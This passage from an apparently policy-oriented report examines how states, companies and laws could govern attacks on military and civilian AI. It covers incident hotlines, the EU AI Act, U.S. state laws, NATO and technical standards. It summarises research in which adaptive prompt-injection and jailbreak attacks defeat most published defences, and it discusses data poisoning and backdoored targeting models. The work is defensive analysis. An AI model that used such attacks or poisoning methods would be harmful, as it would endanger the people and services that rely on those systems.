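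Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, therefore propose routine meetings as well as an emergency line. Officials would agree on definitions, share information about risks, set notification procedures and review incidents together. The proposal adapts a 1998 agreement under which the U.S. and Chinese militaries discuss safety at sea. They conclude from earlier dialogues that talks last when they are regular, narrow and beneficial to both sides. Officers who have already agreed on a notification form and practised sending it are less likely to need their leaders' permission in a crisis.

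### What an incident notification could contain

Suppose an attacker feeds false data to a nuclear-armed state's warning AI, as in the sixth example attack. The AI reports a missile launch, and some bomber crews start their engines before officers reject the warning. The rival's satellites may have seen the bombers, so the government has good reason to explain the activity quickly. It might send the following message.

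| Item | Contents |
|---|---|
| Sender and time | National warning centre, message 1, 03:45 UTC, with an authentication code agreed in advance |
| What happened | "At 03:10 an AI system used in missile warning reported several launches. Officers checked the sensors directly and found none. They rejected the warning at 03:19." |
| What you may have seen | "Some bomber crews started their engines. No aircraft took off. All engines were off by 03:40." |
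| Suspected cause | "We suspect that someone altered the data, with moderate confidence. We have not ruled out a malfunction. We are not accusing any government." |
| Present state | "We have disconnected the AI system. Officers are using direct sensor data." |
| Requests | "Have your own systems given false warnings since midnight? Please preserve the records of the two servers listed below, which are in your territory." |
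| Next message | "We will send an update at 09:00, even if we have learned nothing new." |

The message leaves out the model's name, how the false data got in and which check exposed it, because an attacker could use this information. Even the server addresses reveal how far the investigators have traced the attack, so the sender might withhold the addresses until the rival has answered the question about its own systems.

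The line about the bombers is probably the most useful, because the rival can check it. Without a claim the rival can check, a government could order an alert and blame it on an imaginary hacker. The authentication code is necessary because a third country could send a fake message. Shoker and colleagues warn that a third country might want to exploit a hotline between two rivals.

Later messages could include more technical evidence. Columbus (2026), in *From Traditional to Agentic AI*, suggests that states agree on a common format for recording what AI agents do, so they could compare records without exposing their models or training data. RAND Europe also recommends reviewing an attack afterward to establish its source and effects, and committing to prevent a recurrence.

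### Promises from companies

Governments can't keep many of these promises without the companies that build and host military AI. *Industry responsibility in developing military AI* (Khotcholava, 2026) points out that companies make design choices long before an army deploys a system. UNIDIR and the UN human rights office are developing voluntary guidelines for these companies, and contributors include Microsoft, Hitachi America and the Japan Defense Technology Foundation. UNIDIR's *Framework of Responsible Industry Behaviour for AI in the Military Domain* covers the whole life of a system, from design, data and testing to maintenance after delivery.

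Contributors don't have to endorse the result or commit to anything, and some have chosen to remain anonymous. That makes them easier to recruit but harder to hold to the guidelines. The framework is also meant to clarify for governments what responsible purchasing involves, so it could have more effect through procurement. A defence ministry could write parts of it into a contract, for instance by requiring a supplier to record the origin of training data and report suspected tampering within a day. A supplier that hid an incident would then be in breach of contract, which is easier to act on than a breach of a voluntary guideline.

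### Whether such promises restrain anyone

Sceptics can point to the cyber norms. Government experts, including one from Russia, agreed in 2015 that states should not damage one another's critical infrastructure. That December, hackers cut the power to more than 200,000 customers in Ukraine, and American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack. States have not added to the norms since. Wired-Gov's *UN Norms* calls the 2015 agreement the "high-water mark" of UN cyber talks, because states did not want to go further.

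The 2015 promise by the United States and China not to steal trade secrets for commercial gain has a more mixed record. The security company FireEye found that intrusions by Chinese groups fell sharply, but the fall began in 2014, before the promise and around the time the United States indicted five Chinese officers for hacking. By 2018, American officials were accusing China of breaking the promise. The threat of punishment may have reduced intrusions as much as the promise did, and that threat depended on the United States being able to identify the hackers.

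Without attribution, a government can sign a norm, break it in secret and keep the credit for signing. Defenders of norms can reply that a norm also gives cautious officials and lawyers in a government a reason to reject an operation. This is plausible but almost impossible to test, because outsiders wouldn't hear about the rejected operations. It is also least likely to be true of governments whose officials can't safely object.

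States also want to keep the option of attacking AI. Conti recommends that the United States poison its adversaries' data, and deterrence by sabotage would require governments to keep the ability to cripple a rival's project. States are therefore unlikely to make a general promise not to attack military AI, but they may accept narrow promises that require them to give up little. In 2022, the United States promised not to conduct destructive tests of direct-ascent anti-satellite missiles. It had already shown in 2008 that it could destroy a satellite and had little need to do so again. That December, 155 states supported a UN resolution calling for the same commitment.

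Most governments would also give up little by making a similar promise not to poison medical datasets or provoke false nuclear warnings. But poisoning leaves no evidence comparable to the debris from a satellite test, which other countries can track. The promise would mainly show what a state considered unacceptable and make it harder for that state to defend such an act if a whistleblower or a captured file later exposed it.

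In *National Security AI and the Hurdles to International Regulation* (2023), Ashley Deeks, a law professor and former White House legal adviser, thinks comparisons with nuclear arms control are deeply flawed. She expects the regulation of military and intelligence AI to roughly follow the path of hostile cyber operations. In her view, global agreement will be very difficult without an international crisis. She expects close allies to discuss standards among themselves and much of the work to take place inside individual governments.

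Events since 2023 partly support this. States have agreed on voluntary declarations more easily than on a treaty, but the two main rivals have also agreed on a channel, which is more cooperation than Deeks's emphasis on like-minded states would suggest. Deeks was mainly concerned with how states use AI, and her argument is less reassuring when applied to attacks on AI. She expects states to counter their adversaries' misuse of AI with sanctions and prosecution, but also with espionage and covert action. A government that used espionage or covert action to enforce its own idea of acceptable AI might steal a rival's model weights or poison its data.

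## Commitments to make AI systems resilient

A resilience commitment is a state's promise to make its own AI systems hard to attack and quick to recover, whatever other states do. A norm against poisoning data is of little use unless rivals accept it and victims can identify violators. But a government can clean its data and keep a spare model without a rival's agreement and without knowing who the attacker was.

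Resilience also reduces what an attacker can expect to gain, which is roughly

*p* × *h* × *t* − *c*,

where *p* is the chance that the attack works, *h* is the value to the attacker of each day of disruption, *t* is the number of days until the victim recovers, and *c* is the cost of attacking. If the defender halves both *p* and *t*, the gain before costs falls to a quarter. A threat of punishment would raise *c*, but only for an attacker who expects to be identified. Poisoning is so cheap, though, that an attack with a small chance of success may still be worth trying. Resilience will probably limit the damage more reliably than it deters anyone.

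*The End of the Gray Zone* (Bahrami, Chang and colleagues, 2026), which is mainly about attackers who use AI to hack, argues that international norms lack enforcement and that governments can't control capable models whose weights are already public. It concludes that the remaining option is to harden the likely targets, and recommends that the United States make this mandatory.

### The security duty in the EU AI Act

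The EU AI Act is unusually explicit in requiring "high-risk" AI systems to resist attacks. These include many systems used in hiring, border control, and the supply of water and electricity. Under *Article 15*, they must withstand attempts by unauthorised outsiders to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, their providers (the companies that develop them or sell them under their own name) must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, tampering with pre-trained components, deceptive inputs and attacks on confidentiality.

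Article 15 places this duty on the company that trains the model. The duty therefore applies whether or not the person who uploaded corrupted images to a public collection broke into anything, which is the main puzzle in cybercrime law. Article 15 does not name prompt injection, but a hidden instruction is arguably an input designed to make a model make a mistake.

The EU AI Act's wording is stricter about accidents than about attacks. Systems must be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults, while security measures need only be "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks". Machine-learning researchers use "robustness" for both problems, and *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte et al.) compares the provisions with that research and finds shortcomings. Having both duties still helps when nobody can tell sabotage from malfunction, because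 the provider must deal with the failure either way.

None of this applies yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, gives the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas such as hiring and critical infrastructure, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

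European standards bodies contributed to the delay by missing two deadlines for the technical standards that should explain what the Act requires. By October 2026 they had published one, on quality management. Companies therefore have no official European standard for how much resistance to poisoning is "appropriate".

Most providers will also assess their own systems. The European Commission's *Article 43*, which shows the text before the 2026 amendments, requires an outside assessor for some biometric systems but lets providers in the other listed areas rely on internal control. A company selling a model that balances a power grid would therefore certify its own defences. National authorities can investigate later and impose fines, but they would have little reason to investigate if a backdoor were well hidden.

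#### The military exclusion

The Act does not apply to AI used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes" (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 2*). In the poisoned dataset case, the rival's targeting model would be outside the Act even if the rival were an EU member. Because of the word "exclusively", an army's use of a diagnostic model does not exempt the version of the same model sold to a hospital.

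*Recital 24* of the Act, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, justifies the defence exclusion partly on the ground that public international law governs defence. But international law has no equivalent of the Act's Article 15. The closest is the legal review of new weapons under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I.

#### General-purpose models

The EU AI Act's rules for the most capable general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Providers of models that pose "systemic risk" must adequately protect both the model and its physical infrastructure, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55*. They must also report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them.

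This duty covers theft of weights and sabotage of a training run. It also covers the data centre, where "adequate" cybersecurity presumably means locks, guards and access controls. The duty could not reasonably require a company to defend the data centre against missiles.

### Incident reporting in California and New York

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act regulate developers of frontier models, which both laws define as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The main duties apply to developers with annual revenues above $500 million. The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) requires these developers to publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer, including by insiders. New York's wording is nearly identical.

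Neither law sets a minimum level of security. A company breaks the law if it fails to publish a framework or departs from the one it published, so cautious lawyers have a reason to keep the promises modest.

The reporting duties differ mostly in their deadlines. California gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" after discovering it, while New York gives them 72 hours from when they reasonably believe one has occurred. Both require developers to warn the relevant authorities within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

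The definition of an incident leaves out most attacks on AI. Under the New York bill, as printed by the New York State Senate (2026), unauthorised access to weights, or their theft or modification, counts only if it "results in death or bodily injury". California has the same limit. If a foreign intelligence service copied a company's best model, the company would not have to report the theft under this provision unless someone was hurt. The sabotaged training run would not count as an incident either, even if the company discovered it.

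New York's legislature initially went further. A National Law Review summary of what appears to be the earlier version of the act lists theft of weights and unauthorised access to them as incidents. The governor signed the narrower version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The state could still widen the duty without a new statute, because the act lets its oversight office consider additional reporting requirements.

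That office is part of New York's Department of Financial Services and will review the reports. The state's attorney general, who can sue for penalties, announced an AI enforcement unit in November (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). When the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, the maximum penalty will be $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The smallest companies that the main duties cover have $500 million in annual revenue, and $1 million is 0.2% of that. In California, companies report to the Office of Emergency Services, and the attorney general enforces the law.

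Incident reports are confidential in both states, which should make companies more willing to report breaches but may leave other developers with too little information to protect themselves. New York's office will publish anonymised annual summaries from 2028, but these will probably come too late to help stop an attack that is still spreading.

### NATO's promises

NATO's resilience commitments partly cover the military systems that the EU Act leaves out. Article 3 of the North Atlantic Treaty obliges members to maintain and develop their capacity to resist armed attack. In 2016, they agreed on seven baseline requirements for civilian life in a crisis, including resilient energy supplies, communications and transport. At the 2025 summit in The Hague, most members pledged to spend 5% of GDP on defence and security by 2035, including up to 1.5% of GDP on areas such as critical infrastructure,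 networks and resilience.

Unlike these commitments, NATO's 2021 AI strategy singles out AI. In it, members accepted that adversaries would try to exploit flaws in military AI, and said they would strive to protect it from interference, manipulation and sabotage. They also called for security certification and audits that stress-test systems.

"Strive" is a weak commitment, and the strategy is a political document. NATO's staff assess members' progress on resilience, but governments supply much of the information and publish little of it. At most, a member with a badly protected targeting model would face awkward questions from its allies. They have a strong reason to ask, because a poisoned model in one army could mislead every headquarters that receives its data.

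### Technical standards

Technical standards give engineers more detail than laws and summit declarations do. Around the start of 2026, the European standards body ETSI published EN 304 223, a set of baseline security requirements for AI models and systems. Its thirteen principles run from design to the disposal of old models and data, and cover threats such as data poisoning and prompt injection. Developers are also expected to document where their data came from. ETSI based the standard on a British code of practice.

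In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. Bahrami and colleagues criticize it for concentrating on unintended failures such as bias. A later NIST document, IR 8596, deals directly with securing the components of AI systems, but they think the whole approach still relies too much on checking compliance at a single moment, since a model that passes may face new kinds of attack within months.

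Both sets of documents are voluntary, and no inspector enforces them. The ETSI standard is not yet a harmonised standard, which would create a presumption of compliance with the AI Act. Like UNIDIR's guidelines for companies, both sets can become binding through contracts. Bahrami and colleagues point out that the Pentagon and other federal agencies have already turned NIST's cybersecurity guidance into strict purchasing rules.

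### How well defences hold

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, is trying to find out how well battlefield AI withstands attacks. Its SABER programme (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness), launched in 2025, is building a team to attack AI-enabled ground and air systems with deceptive inputs, hacking and electronic warfare. An earlier DARPA programme, GARD, focused on defences and how to evaluate them. SABER does not appear to have published any measured results, and detailed ones may stay secret because they could show an enemy which attacks work on American drones.

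Published results from civilian researchers are discouraging. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested twelve defences meant to protect language models against prompt injection and jailbreaks (prompts that make a model ignore its safety rules). The designers of most of these defences had reported that almost no attacks succeeded, but they had often tested against fixed collections of known attacks. Nasr's team instead adapted its attacks to each defence and kept adjusting them, succeeding more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. Human contestants also got past the defences they faced.

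Researchers have studied image models for longer, and the best ones still make many mistakes under attack. In 2024, Bartoldson and colleagues reported a classifier that got about 94% of small test pictures right without an attack, but about 74% when an attacker could change each pixel slightly. They estimated that perfect robustness on this test was impossible, partly because some altered pictures also fooled people. An army could use paint to change a truck's appearance far more than the test allowed, so the test is weak evidence of how well a drone would identify a truck painted with a pattern.

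AI is also helping defenders, at least with ordinary software. Bahrami and colleagues describe a 2025 DARPA competition in which automated systems found 86% of the flaws that organisers had planted in 54 million lines of code, and correctly patched 68%. A programmer can fix a faulty line of code and test the result, but nobody knows how to remove the weakness that lets a pattern cause a model to make errors, which is spread across the model's weights.

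These results suggest relying less on the model and more on the system around it. Article 15 mentions backups and fail-safe plans. An agent that reads outside email could, for example, need a person's approval before it changes a city's water pumps, so that an injection that fools the agent doesn't stop the water.

### Attack speed and recovery speed

Bahrami and colleagues propose comparing the velocity of attack, V_a, with the velocity of recovery, V_r. If V_a/V_r is greater than 1, damage occurs faster than the victim can repair it. They developed the ratio for AI-enabled cyberattacks, such as an automated campaign that keeps causing new faults in a power grid while engineers inspect substations by hand. An outage that is reversible in principle could then last for weeks.

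The ratio can also describe repeated poisoning of a model. Suppose an attacker successfully poisons an army's targeting model every 90 days. The table compares two armies, using figures invented for illustration.

| Stage of recovery | Unprepared army | Prepared army |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing that the model is faulty | 120 days | 30 days |
| Finding and removing the poisoned data | 30 days | 5 days |
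| Retraining | 20 days | 10 days |
| Testing | 20 days | 10 days |
| Loading the new model onto drones | 20 days | 5 days |
| Total | 210 days | 60 days |
| V_a/V_r (total ÷ 90) | 2.3 | 0.67 |

An army can catch up only if its ratio is below 1. The unprepared army's ratio is 2.3, so it never does. Faster computers would hardly help, because halving the retraining time lowers the ratio only to 2.2, while halving the time it takes to notice the fault lowers it to 1.7. The prepared army does catch up, but it is still far from safe because it relies on a faulty model for 60 days out of every 90.

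Switching to an older model as soon as someone notices a fault would shorten the period of danger. But Bahrami and colleagues warn that attackers can corrupt backups too, so a victim restores the damage along with the data. Poisoned datasets make this especially likely. In the example where the fault appears after two years, every model saved since the army first used the dataset may contain the fault. The army would need a spare model trained on different data, or people who can still do the work without AI.

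Data poisoning differs from cyberattacks in two ways. One retraining can remove several poisons at once, so the backlog need not grow as the ratio implies. The attacker also has to wait for the developer to collect new data, however fast AI can write poisoned documents. An army that retrains more often can repair its model sooner, but each round gives the attacker another chance to poison it unless the army checks the new data first.

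### Who should pay

Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* that the European Commission estimates the extra cost of complying with the AI Act at €23,850 to €40,400 for certain high-risk systems. That is a serious expense for a start-up with three products, though a small one for a large bank. The legal scholar Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Act demands too much of high-risk AI and that the 2026 amendments mostly bought time.

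It also seems unfair to make a private company defend itself against a foreign intelligence service. Governments do not expect other businesses to provide their own air defence. But a company that trains on unchecked data passes much of the risk to its customers, so it will probably spend too little on security if left alone.

The case for public money is strongest for shared resources. Many companies rely on the same free datasets and software, and each can hope that another will pay to secure them. Bahrami and colleagues want the US government to pay the volunteers who maintain open-source software to check AI-generated patches. Governments could likewise pay the maintainers of public datasets to screen uploads. This would protect everyone who trains on the data, including companies too small to do their own screening.

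### Whether a stronger defence invites attack

A state that no longer fears sabotage may become more willing to sabotage others. The United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences in the 1972 ABM Treaty largely out of a similar worry that a well-defended country might risk striking first. Supporters of deterrence by sabotage have the same concern about AI projects that rivals can't reach.

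The comparison is weaker for most military AI, because a model that resists poisoning does not protect its owner from missiles or other ordinary retaliation. The concern is more serious for a project close to superintelligence, if sabotage short of war really is the only thing restraining its owner.

How protecting an AI system affects rivals depends heavily on which system a state protects. Protecting hospital records threatens no one, and a nuclear power is better off if its rival's warning centre can recognise false data. But a drone that is hard to fool is a better weapon, and rivals will treat it as one. Governments that want to reassure each other could therefore start with warning systems and civilian services. They could also share defensive methods openly, as ETSI does by publishing its standard.

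Testing is harder to make reassuring to other states, because a team like SABER's has to invent ways of defeating military AI, and most of them would also work on an enemy's drones.
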